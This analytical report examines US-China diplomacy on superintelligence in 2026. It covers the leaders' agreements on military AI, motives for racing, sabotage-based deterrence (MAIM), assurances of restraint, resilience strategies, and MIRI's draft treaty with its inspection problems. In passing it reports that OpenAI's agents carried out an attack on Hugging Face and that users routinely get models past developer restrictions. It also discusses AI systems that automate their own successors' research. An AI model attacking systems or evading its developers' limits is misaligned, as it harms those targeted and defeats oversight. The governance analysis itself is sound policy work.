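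US officials immediately set limits on the talks. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reports. Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)).

Bessent was more specific on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This is the part of the talks closest to a cap on capability, because two governments cannot keep one unless they agree on how to measure capability. But Bessent spoke of sharing methods, which would not tell either side how capable the other's models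 are. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries, telling the audience to "harbor no illusions".

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that China's account of the meeting mentions an action plan for "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", and that the White House had not yet published its own account. The next day Trump told reporters in Washington that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", because superintelligence "may be too super", but he gave no details. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) treats the announcement as a significant change for a president who had always argued that regulation would help China.

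The change may be smaller than it sounds. At the APEC summit, Trump had said that the United States opposed anything that would "control or stifle" the technology. Both statements can be true if the guardrails are aimed at accidents and criminals and do not limit AI's capabilities. KJZZ also notes that Trump was under pressure at home, where a series of technology outages had led him to replace the White House cyber director.

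| Occasion | What the two sides agreed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | A formal dialogue, and a planned protocol against misuse by non-state groups | What the protocol would require |
| Washington, September | A named dialogue and a channel for incidents | What counts as an incident |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | Human involvement in major military decisions, by word of mouth | The meaning of "major" and "involved", and any means of checking |
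| Trump's press conference, 20 November | "Joint guardrails", in Trump's words | Their content and timing |

The two presidents expected to meet a fourth time in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Humans in military decisions

Bessent revealed the military understanding in a CNBC interview on 20 November, saying first that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would cover a drone choosing to attack a single truck, and the second probably would not. VOA reports that neither version appeared in a written statement after the talks. More than a week after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, wrote that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. In 2024, President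 Biden and Xi had reached a narrower agreement that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, which the White House put in writing.

The understanding restricts how armies use AI, but a superintelligence could still design the weapons, choose the targets and plan the attack, as long as a general gave the order. Even close supervision may be a weak check. If software proposes 500 targets an hour and one officer must approve them, the officer has about seven seconds to review each.

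Human involvement slows an army somewhat. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies can. An army that waits for a person to approve each strike may lose to one that does not, so armies would be most tempted to ignore the understanding in a fast-moving war. Liao also thinks that commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI's recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay with people. A rival would struggle to detect this, because a missile looks the same on radar whether an officer or a program launched it.

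Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to such a rule, because automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. The United States has not settled the matter for its own forces either. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human judgement in warfare, but Congress has passed neither, according to an Epoch Times article (Frudd, 2026).

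Washington and Beijing could accept the understanding easily because an accidental war would hurt both, and because leaders generally want to keep control of their own armies anyway. Bessent told CNBC that it had "nothing to do with competition". That is probably right, so the understanding is little evidence of what either country would demand for giving up a lead.

### Winning, and trillions of dollars

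Within a few days of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump gave two reasons for resisting limits on AI. He gave the first at his press conference on 20 November, saying that the United States was first and China second, and adding, "But whoever wins SI wins." He had used almost the same words in September. He gave the second to Aishah Hasnie, a Fox News correspondent, after the APEC summit. Frudd reports that Trump was open to "reasonable" regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". This was probably not the interview promoted in The White House's *President Trump Talks China, Iran, Super Intelligence, and the Path Ahead* (2026), which he gave live on the evening of 18 November, American time, before the summit had ended.

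Bessent said "We must stay ahead" in the CNBC interview in which he announced the military understanding. The interviewer asked how Washington could work with China on military AI while also trying to win the race, and Bessent replied that these were two very different matters.

The slogan about winning sounds military, but Trump did not say what winning would bring. David Sacks, as his AI adviser, defined it as a world running on American technology, which is a mostly commercial goal. The remark about trillions is plainly economic. Taken at face value, the two reasons are a lead over China and wealth, with no mention of weapons.

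If both countries kept a ceiling, nobody would win superintelligence, so the first reason would lose much of its force. It would keep some, because Trump also told Fox that "we're leading in AI by a lot", and a government that expects to win still gives something up under a shared ceiling. The second reason would remain, because the growth and profits from AI above the ceiling would still be lost.

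Trump probably does not mean the slogan literally. The American economy produces about $30 trillion a year, so a one-time loss of $3 trillion would equal about five weeks of output, which is small compared with permanent dominance over every other country. Someone who was sure that the winner would dominate the world would have little reason to mention that loss, and would probably not be offering to sell China older chips. But politicians often give every argument they have, and viewers with retirement savings may care more about the loss than about dominance.

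He may also have been thinking of share prices. At the press conference he complained that the stock market had fallen by $4 trillion in a week, according to the summary that a pro-Trump newsletter published with its transcript (tierneyrealnewsnetwork, *Transcript of Trump Press Conference After Asia Summit Trip, November 20, 2026*, 2026). Two days later Bessent discussed investors' fears of a slower AI buildout (CBS News, *Transcript: Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on "Face the Nation"*, 2026). Share prices are a poor measure of what a country would lose under a ceiling, because they include profits that one company expects to take from another and leave out most of the benefit to patients and customers.

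Bessent's argument for staying ahead is closer to a military one. He told CNBC that Chinese models were behind "any SI-based attack that you see", and that the best defence was for American laboratories to remain at the frontier. The first claim is wrong, since OpenAI's own agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face. The second has some merit, because defenders with better models can find and fix flaws sooner. But if China also kept to a cap, it would limit attackers' models too, and American laboratories could still build defences up to the same level.

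He made a stronger military case in December 2025, after Trump signed an order on AI regulation. He said there was no point in Golden Dome, the planned US missile shield, if Chinese AI could get around it (TASS, *"Золотой купол" будет лишен смысла, если ИИ КНР сможет обойти его*, in Russian). This is the clearest evidence that military value matters in the administration's thinking, because he named a particular weapon whose worth depends on a rival's AI. But in the same remarks he also said AI would be the main source of economic growth. In June 2026 he called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" in AI (Senator Jim Banks's office, *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn*, 2026).

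Economic officials also use the language of national security for commercial matters. On 29 November Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, defended the president's efforts to get Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia. He called it "a national security situation" and said it was crucial to "take the lead and keep the lead on super intelligence" (CBS News' *Transcript: Kevin Hassett on "Face the Nation"* (2026)). It is unclear from the remark whether he was worried about the Chinese army, Nvidia's share price or criticism of the president.

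These statements are good evidence that senior American officials care about being ahead of China, but much weaker evidence that they care more about military advantage than money, because being ahead would bring both. Separating the two motives would require asking Trump whether he would accept a ceiling if he could be sure that China was keeping it. If he accepted, his fear of losing the race would have been the main obstacle, but if he refused because of the trillions of dollars at stake, the civilian loss would be the larger one.

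### What China says it wants

Chinese policy documents focus more on using AI than on being the first to build superintelligence. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set targets under the AI+ initiative for new kinds of AI devices and software agents to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Two months later the Communist Party published recommendations for the 2026 to 2030 five-year plan that call for AI to support every industry and for China to take the lead in applying it there.

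Nearly all of this could continue under a ceiling, but the documents also show some rivalry. The party's recommendations call for extraordinary measures to achieve breakthroughs in chips and basic software, which would make China less dependent on the United States regardless of any limit on AI.

China's foreign ministry has rejected slowing AI development, as Trump has. But Beijing is more open than Washington to international rules, and in 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. It may have reasons other than caution. A country that is behind usually has more to gain from rules that bind the leader, and an organisation founded in China would give Beijing influence over those rules.

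Rendall and colleagues concluded in October 2026 that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They see less secrecy and fewer technology controls than in the nuclear arms race, and note that Chinese leaders do not talk as if they were trying to beat the United States. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the idea of an AI race, as saying that almost all of the idea's promoters are American. Many of them work for technology companies that would benefit from looser regulation.

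The open release of Chinese models supports this judgement. A government trying to win a lasting advantage through superintelligence would probably not let its companies publish their best models for Americans to download. However, a follower loses less than a leader by publishing, and China could stop once its models were ahead.

### Evidence that China may be racing

Rendall and colleagues limit their claim to what China says and does "at any rate in public". This limitation is important because a secret Chinese project might look much like no project. The Soviet Union did not announce its atomic bomb project before its 1949 test.

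Suppose an American analyst starts with a 50% estimate that China is racing to build superintelligence. She thinks there is a 90% chance of seeing today's calm behaviour if China is not racing, and a 50% chance if it is racing in secret. After seeing that behaviour, she should raise her estimate that China is not racing from 50% to about 64%. This is somewhat reassuring, but not enough for a government to rely on for its security.

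Some Chinese companies say they are aiming for superintelligence. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, one of the country's largest technology companies, described AGI as a starting point and superintelligence as the goal. Rendall and colleagues cite an NBC News report from October 2025 on such talk in China. A company's ambition is different from a government's, and executives everywhere make big promises to investors. But Chinese companies depend heavily on the state's approval, so Wu presumably did not expect to be punished for his statement.

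The White House has also accused China of theft, in a memo by Kratsios alleging that Chinese entities were running "industrial-scale" campaigns to take frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). An accusation by a rival government needs independent support. Copying can help a country keep up at low cost, but it is a poor way to get ahead. So even if the accusation is true, it is better evidence that China is determined not to fall behind than that it is trying to take the lead. This difference would matter less if China stole a model good enough to do AI research by itself.

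The army's interest in faster decisions is even weaker evidence, because software that helps a commander react within seconds does not need to be superintelligent, and the Pentagon also wants such software. But this interest does show that China's leaders see AI as more than a tool for factories and hospitals, so for them, too, a cap would have military as well as civilian implications.

China may be holding back only because it lacks chips. Bessent said in November that Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind", The Straits Times reported. A country short of chips would do well to concentrate on adopting AI even if it badly wanted superintelligence, because it could not win a race decided by scale alone. If the shortage explains China's restraint, that restraint could end when its own chips improve. American officials who believe this have reason both to keep their export controls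 and to seek an agreement before the gap closes.

Rendall and colleagues add that American talk of a race could push China to race too, which would be China's best reply in RAND's model. Chinese officials, like American voters, can hear "whoever wins SI wins," and they have little reason to assume that Trump is exaggerating.

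## Deterring a superintelligence project by threat of sabotage

A government that fears its rival is about to build superintelligence could race, sign a treaty, or sabotage the rival's project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base a strategy on sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time. They expect that rivals would sabotage any state's bid for sole control of superintelligence, and that the prospect of sabotage would discourage such a bid.

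The sabotage would escalate in steps. A rival would begin with spying and covert interference, such as corrupting a training run. It could go on to open cyberattacks, then missile strikes on data centres, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. At each step, the side being sabotaged could still back down.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a leading project is easy to sabotage. It needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that they are difficult to bury. Most laboratories guard their secrets badly, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A country could fix these weaknesses, but doing so would slow its research.

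Under MAIM, a state threatens to disable a rival's superintelligence project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishing an attack after it happens. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison helps to explain the idea but makes it look less risky than it is, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

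*The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published in TIME, predicts that MAIM will become "the default regime" and urges the United States to expand its ability to carry out cyberattacks. The prediction alone would reduce what a state gives up by accepting a cap, because superintelligence is worth less to a state if rivals will fight over it.

### What the threat does to the prize

The expected value of a bid for sole control is the value of sole control multiplied by the chance of achieving it, minus the harm of a war multiplied by the chance of causing one. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney guesses at part of this calculation, assuming that the United States leads and China does the sabotage. He gives about a 70% chance that China would expect to be almost completely disempowered. If it did, he gives a 60% chance that it would act forcefully enough to delay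 American AI by at least six months, and if it acted, a 60% chance that Washington would back down. Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance that MAIM works as intended.

On Delaney's figures, the chance that China interferes is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. The other numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and the project has a 50% chance of reaching it without interference, so the project is worth 50. A war would be a loss of 300. If China interferes and Washington backs down, Washington gets nothing from the project. If Washington refuses to back down, there is a 50% chance of war, and otherwise the project continues as before.

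| Situation | Expected value of the bid |
|---|---|
| China never interferes | 50 |
| China may interfere, and Washington always backs down | 29 |
| China may interfere, and Washington backs down 60% of the time | 8 |
| China may interfere, and Washington never backs down | −23.5 |

On these numbers, the leader would lose 8 from a ceiling instead of 50. If the loss from the war were 400, the bid would have a slightly negative value, and the leader would gain by accepting a ceiling that both sides kept.

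Washington seems to do best by always backing down, but Delaney points out that China would be more likely to interfere if it expected this. If China interfered whenever it felt threatened, which is 70% of the time, the value of this policy would fall from 29 to 15.

A bigger prize can also lower the value of the bid, because it gives China more reason to interfere. If the prize doubles to 200, fear of it raises the chance of Chinese interference to 80%, and Washington still backs down 60% of the time, the bid is worth −12. People who argue for racing because the winner would dominate the world usually leave out this effect, even though the same belief would alarm the loser just as much.

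The discount applies to sole control, because the threat is aimed at one state pulling ahead. Two countries that advanced at the same pace might still gain the economic growth and medical advances that a ceiling would deny them. Delaney describes the recommended version of MAIM as both countries raising their capabilities slowly under a continuing threat. In practice, sabotage would be hard to limit to dangerous projects. The same data centre can train a dangerous model and run a bank's customer service, so a missile would also destroy uses of AI that a ceiling would allow.

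This depends on how seriously the leader takes the threat. If Washington put the chance of interference at 10%, the bid would be worth 40, and the threat would have changed little.

### Seeing a project in time

A rival has to know about a project before it can sabotage it. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that intelligence agencies could detect one. Chips and data centres are visible, but progress also comes from better algorithms, which are not. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations by releasing R1, a model that cost much less than comparable American models.

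Intelligence agencies would also have to watch many laboratories at once. China probably has the easier job, because American companies are more open and have poor security. A project could deliberately mislead the agencies watching it, and the spying could make a rival suspicious, since an agent who can watch a project can also steal from it.

It is dangerous both to miss a real superintelligence project and to raise a false alarm. Arnold imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and mistake it for a superintelligence project. False alarms like this could easily be common. Suppose there is a 5% chance in a given year that a rival is close to superintelligence, and that analysts would raise an alarm in 90% of the real cases and 10% of the others. Then only about a third of their alarms would be real.

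Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right that a frightened government might attack even without a written strategy. But a government that had already prepared, practised and openly threatened sabotage could act on a false alarm faster than one that had not.

They also answer that there would be time to respond. They expect the leap to superintelligence to come from an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems do all the research on their successors without human help, and they say most projections have this taking months to years. David Abecassis, one of the critics they answer, thinks it could take days to weeks.

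Delaney notes that a very slow advance would never give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, and a very fast one would be over before anyone reacted. MAIM therefore works best at speeds in between. He expects an intermediate speed because progress so far has been fairly steady, though automated research might change that.

### Delay or defeat

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt to advanced AI, expects sabotage to cause little more than delay. According to its paper *Refining MAIM* (2025), developers monitor a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and go back to an earlier saved copy. Destroying the hardware by cyberattack is harder still. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached, and operators who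 saw chips failing could cut the power. In two tabletop exercises about superintelligence, players often had the United States and China sabotage each other covertly, which slowed both projects but did not stop them. *Refining MAIM* notes that this is a small sample.

Delay matters because deterrence can work by denial, which convinces a state that it will fail, or by punishment, which threatens consequences that outweigh the benefits of success. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr raise a problem for denial in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that stops its own programme loses about as much as it would if a rival destroyed it, so it may as well continue and hope to succeed.

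In the example above, if sabotage stopped the project 80% of the time and carried no risk of war, continuing would still be worth 10. A state would continue as long as the remaining work cost less than that. To deter it, sabotage would have to succeed almost every time, or the rival would have to add some punishment. MIRI thinks MAIM would come to rely on punishment, which is more likely to end in war.

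Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even against a state that continues its project. The state would have to divert money and engineers to protecting its data centres, and a rival could aim its threats at the most dangerous methods, such as automated research, making safer ones more attractive. If the state still refused to negotiate, everyone would at least know its intentions.

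MIRI may also set the standard too high. Rivals can prevent sole control by erasing a project's lead, without ending the project. In AISI's tests of hacking ability, the American lead over Chinese open-weight models was only about half a year, so a six-month delay would remove most or all of it. But the saboteur would have to strike again each time the leader recovered, and its own project would be exposed to sabotage too. Two rivals end up in this position in Root's model of the race.

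A more drastic method is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the United States, creating an electromagnetic pulse that damages electronics over a wide area. Delaney thinks a few such explosions would set AI development back by years. But this would be an act of nuclear war, and few governments would believe a threat to do it.

### Where the line falls

A threat deters only if the other side knows roughly what would trigger it. Hendrycks and colleagues regard an intelligence recursion as the clearest trigger. Hendrycks has described it as thousands of AI systems doing fully automated research for months, in a way that rivals could detect and disrupt.

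MIRI objects that this line comes too late, when there is little room for error. Automation also arrives gradually, so a laboratory whose models do a tenth of the research this year and a fifth the next never does anything sudden enough to justify a missile strike. An earlier line, drawn at the ability to do such research, would not be much clearer, because a model trained to write software also gets better at AI research without anyone intending it. Developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will do, and they often make it more capable after training.

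A further objection is that the scheme is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of sabotage would let a state demand inspections. But the state cannot credibly threaten to enforce a limit it cannot monitor, and it needs the inspections to monitor it.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence has never required exact lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has tested the threshold by taking down the American power grid. Delaney gives the example of Russian pilots near NATO territory, who are more careful because they could be shot down, even though they do not know exactly what would provoke it.

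These cases support ambiguity when crossing the line by accident does limited harm and both sides can see that somebody has crossed it. Radar can detect a Russian jet, but nobody outside a laboratory can easily tell whether its AI systems are doing 60% of the research or 95%. The examples therefore weaken the demand for precision but leave MIRI's objection about monitoring largely intact.

MIRI suggests drawing the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centres, both of which are easier to see. This would make the threat more workable, but a country that complied would lose some economic growth and medical progress that it could keep under a ceiling on capability.

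### Threatening a nuclear power

A threat by China or the United States to use cyberattacks against a rival's data centres is credible, since each already hacks the other. Hendrycks and Khoja note that cyber commands exist to prepare such attacks and need little persuading to launch them. A threat to use missiles is less credible, because no nuclear power has bombed another's mainland industry and Washington could promise to retaliate.

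Suppose China put its chance of being disempowered at 30%, thought a strike on American data centres would halve it, and regarded disempowerment as exactly as bad as nuclear war. A strike would then make sense only if the chance that it started a nuclear war was below 15%. A cyberattack might carry a risk of only 1%, but it would reduce the chance of disempowerment by much less than a strike would. The severe steps that might work are therefore harder to threaten credibly than the mild ones. Starting with mild steps helps, as Delaney says, because a government that has already taken three of them is more believable when it threatens a fourth. This helps China less, because its many past "final warnings" came to little.

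Whether China would put the danger at 30% depends on how confident it is in its own nuclear forces. A government has little reason to bomb a rival's superintelligence project if it is confident that its submarines would survive, but a strong reason to act early if it expects to lose its deterrent. The case for expecting such strikes is therefore only as strong as the case that superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, treats MAIM as a leading example of the "hype" about AI's effect on deterrence.

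Hendrycks and Khoja say that attitudes will change, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Rehman and colleagues call the threat to sabotage a rival "unilateral and coercive", and Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this describes the bid for dominance better than the defence against it. The threat's credibility depends partly on who is seen as the aggressor, because a leader who cannot justify a strike to the public or to allies is less likely to order one. Today most governments would probably see an attack on a commercial data centre as aggression. Hendrycks and Khoja also worry that Russia, which has a weak AI industry, might prefer preventive war if it could neither steal nor disrupt the leading models.

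MAIM is therefore somewhat plausible as a prediction about spying and cyberattack, but much less so as a prediction about missiles. A leader should lower the expected gain from a superintelligence project to account for steady interference and a small chance of disaster. That small chance can still be the largest factor in the decision, because a nuclear war would be so destructive.

### Promising not to use a lead

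The leader could also try to reduce the fear that would provoke sabotage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States might convince rivals that it would not threaten their survival, even if superintelligence made that easy. The paper calls such a threat "trampling".

Promises of this kind are hard to believe for two reasons. A state that gains overwhelming power may stop caring about the penalties that keep it honest today, and its intentions may change, for example under a new president. This weakens the usual ways of making a promise believable. Public pledges work when voters or other countries can punish a leader for breaking them, but American voters might not mind a broken promise to Beijing, and other countries might no longer have the power to object. Making a large sacrifice in advance does not help either. An aggressive state would make the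 same sacrifice, because it has even more to gain than a peaceful one from avoiding an attack while it builds its advantage.

A deposit would work better in principle. The United States would place assets beyond its control and lose them if it broke its word. In Patell and Guest's model, this restrains an aggressive state only if the deposit is worth at least as much as the state would gain by trampling others, and nobody knows how to arrange a deposit that large.

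Developers could also build the promise into the AI by writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave, or by using special hardware to prevent certain abilities. But users regularly get models to do things their developers tried to forbid. Rivals would also have to check that no secret model existed, and that an apparently harmless model had not designed a useful weapon or an obedient successor.

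Hendrycks and Khoja think Russia would take no comfort from American assurances. Patell and Guest mostly agree if the rival is certain the United States will gain such power, but they argue that real rivals will be unsure. According to the appendix to their paper, such a rival holds back from war if p ≤ c/V, where p is the chance that a restrained state turns aggressive, c is the cost of a preventive war to the rival and V is what the rival would lose by being trampled.

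If the war would be a fifth as bad as that loss, the rival holds back only while it puts the chance of aggression at 20% or less, which would require a lot of trust from Beijing. But suppose the rival also thinks there is only a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, and a 60% chance that the United States would get it. It would then hold back even if it thought there was a two-in-three chance that the United States would use the advantage for aggression. Modest reassurance might be enough under these conditions, but it would become inadequate as superintelligence came to look nearer and more certain.

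### Making second place survivable

RAND's Frelinger and Mueller start from the possibility that the United States will not win the AI race. Their proposal, AGI Rideout, calls for a more resilient AI industry and counters to a rival's AI-enabled weapons. It aims to let the United States avoid disaster however the technology develops and keep its options open, rather than to win the race or slow it down. They take inspiration from the developments that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

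Missile submarines made a lead in missiles much less useful, though they did not stop the Soviet Union from building better ones. Similar measures against superintelligence might include command networks that do not depend on one another, spare power supplies for cities, and defences against swarms of drones.

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes combining resilience with restraint as an alternative to threatening preventive war. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, thinks a resilient country that lost the sprint to advanced AI might not only survive but later pull ahead.

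Resilience has a great advantage over restraint because it does not depend on the leader's good intentions. But it takes years to build, and nobody can be sure which weapons a superintelligence would invent. A rival may also misread it. Chinese planners could worry that an American programme to counter AI weapons would make it easier for the United States to strike first, as Gorbachev worried about Reagan's missile shield.

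### The effect on a later ceiling

Restraint and resilience both make it less tempting to break an agreement, but they have opposite effects on how much a country gives up by joining it. The earlier RAND-based example shows why. With a military prize of 50, the first country gets 150 and the second gets 10, and each country has an even chance of being first. Suppose either that American restraint cuts the prize to 20 when the United States wins, or that American resilience cuts it to 20 when China wins.

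| Policy | What the US expects from a race | What China expects | Each side's temptation to accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 80 | 80 | 28 |
| US restraint | 65 | 95 | 22 |
| US resilience | 95 | 65 | 22 |
| The same policy on both sides | 80 | 80 | 16 |

If only the United States adopted restraint, it would have less to lose from a later ceiling and China would have more, because the United States would already have given up part of the prize. If only the United States became resilient, it would have more to lose from a ceiling and China would have less, because the United States would expect to do well even in a race it might lose. When both countries adopt the same policy, neither's expected loss changes, and the temptation to accelerate drops below the example's shared risk of 20, so cooperation becomes possible.

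The figures in the restraint row apply only if China believes the promise. If it does not, China's own figures stay at 80 and 28, and Washington has given something up without making China any less afraid. With American resilience, China has to believe only that the defences would work. Resilience is therefore the better first step for a government that distrusts its rival, though restraint would do more to reduce what the leading country gives up by accepting a ceiling. The methods for proving restraint would also be useful later, because verifying a ceiling includes showing that no secret model exists.

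A threat of sabotage could help enforce a ceiling once it existed. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary governments would accept a voluntary halt unless they could detect and stop violations. In the rough model of a lasting ceiling, where the military prize is worth 50 and a catastrophe is worth -90, a country that secretly exceeded the ceiling would gain 60. If sabotage stopped half of such attempts, and each attempt carried a 10% chance of a war worth -300, the expected gain would be zero.

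Resilience could undo this deterrence if a country applied it to the wrong things. A state that buried and guarded its training centres might reduce the chance of successful sabotage from 50% to 20%, and breaking out would again be worth 18. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening AI projects, which rivals could take as a drastic escalation. But if the likely victims had protected their power grids and command networks well enough to cut the military prize to 20, breaking out would be worth −6 even with hardened training centres. Governments that might want a ceiling later would do better to protect what a superintelligence could attack than the centres where one might be built.

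## Draft treaties and how they treat military use

Before governments could enforce a ceiling, they would have to agree on what it forbids and how to check compliance. Two documents from late 2025 address these questions in very different detail. The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October, is one sentence long. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), published in November, sets out the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty in 15 articles with extensive notes.

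### One sentence and fifteen articles

The Statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Statement does not mention armed forces, inspectors or computing power. Read literally, the ban covers armies because it covers everyone, but a general could sign without taking a position on whether to let Chinese inspectors into American bases.

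MIRI's draft treaty limits the computation used to train a model, because a model's abilities are hard to predict before training. Countries would ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would require American and Chinese inspectors on site and their written approval. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about 3 × 10^24 operations, so the limit is below what companies had already used. Existing models could stay in use, but nobody could train them much further.

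This ceiling is much lower than superintelligence because Scher and colleagues want to stop development before AGI that could automate AI research, with a margin for error. An army would keep the AI it had when the treaty took effect but go without most later improvements.

The draft would also require countries to declare any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and open it to monitoring. The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule on rented chips starts at about 760 chips of similar power. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. The draft also bans research into better training methods, because the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year.

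### What a military exemption would do

Governments often exempt their armed forces from rules on technology. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Even the standard agreement on nuclear inspections lets a country without nuclear weapons withdraw uranium from inspection to fuel a submarine.

A similar exemption would defeat a cap on superintelligence. A defence ministry could hire a commercial laboratory, take over its data centre and build there the systems that the laboratory could no longer build for itself. A rival country would have to assume that this was happening. In the example built on RAND's model, each country would give up civilian gains worth 80 on average and still face the shared risk of 20. The military contest would also continue, although two equal rivals can expect to gain nothing from it.

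MIRI's draft has no military exemption. Its technical body could permit larger training runs for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, or for anything else its director considers safe, but the United States or China could veto any of these. China could therefore block an American military project that needed a larger run.

Without a military exemption, inspectors would need access to secret sites. Three ordinary AI servers in one building would exceed the limit of 16 chips, so countries would have to declare most military AI centres. Every 90 days each country would update a register of where its clusters are and what chips they contain. It would have to give two weeks' notice before moving a cluster, except in emergencies.

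The draft allows lighter checks at sensitive sites, with more automatic monitoring and fewer visits by foreigners. Scher and colleagues recognise that armies and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring, and that other countries may think the lighter checks unfair. But if inspectors could not tell what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off, so an intelligence agency would have to choose between revealing its work and stopping it.

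### Inspection against secrecy

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman described this problem in a 2020 article, *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. Inspections have to reveal enough to prove that a state is complying, but not so much that the state becomes easier to attack. If no inspection can do both, governments may prefer to pay for an arms race. Coe and Vaynman conclude that this is the main reason arms control is rare.

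The best inspections reveal one fact and little else. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons, without learning anything about the warheads' design. The paper finds no equivalent test for AI. Researchers' methods for working out what happens inside a model do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

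MIRI's draft treaty would count chips and measure electricity, which show how much computing a site could do but not what it is for. To find that out, inspectors could rerun a job that the owner had declared. If the owner were an intelligence agency, they might see its model and the messages it had intercepted. The treaty's technical body would also have to pass everything it learned, unfiltered, to Washington and Beijing, so an American general would have to assume that the Chinese army would read any report on his data centre.

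The register could be dangerous in an ordinary war because it would give an enemy a list of targets. Scher and colleagues count it as an advantage that large, declared sites are easier to watch and disable, but for an officer planning the defence of Taiwan, those sites would also include the computers that run his targeting software.

MIRI's draft treaty protects military secrets by requiring its executive council to agree to any surprise inspection. The council's first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. MIRI modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under the Convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. If China blocked an inspection, the United States would have to rely on satellites, spies and Chinese whistleblowers, to whom the draft offers asylum.

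Inspectors could start visiting data centres soon, but they could not yet carry out the audits meant to catch an owner who is actively lying. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes visits as already feasible, although they take many people and leave gaps between visits. It also describes the highest of four proposed levels of AI audit, which is meant to catch such an owner through short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample chips and continuous monitoring. The researchers who proposed that level say it is not yet feasible. A secret military site in a rival country is the kind of place that would need it.

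### Telling a military project from a commercial one

In 2023 Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe asked why arms control is harder for some technologies with both military and civilian uses. Two factors are how easily an inspector can tell the uses apart and how deeply the technology is built into a country's economy and armed forces. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to look closely, and if the technology is widespread, a close inspection exposes a great deal of other information.

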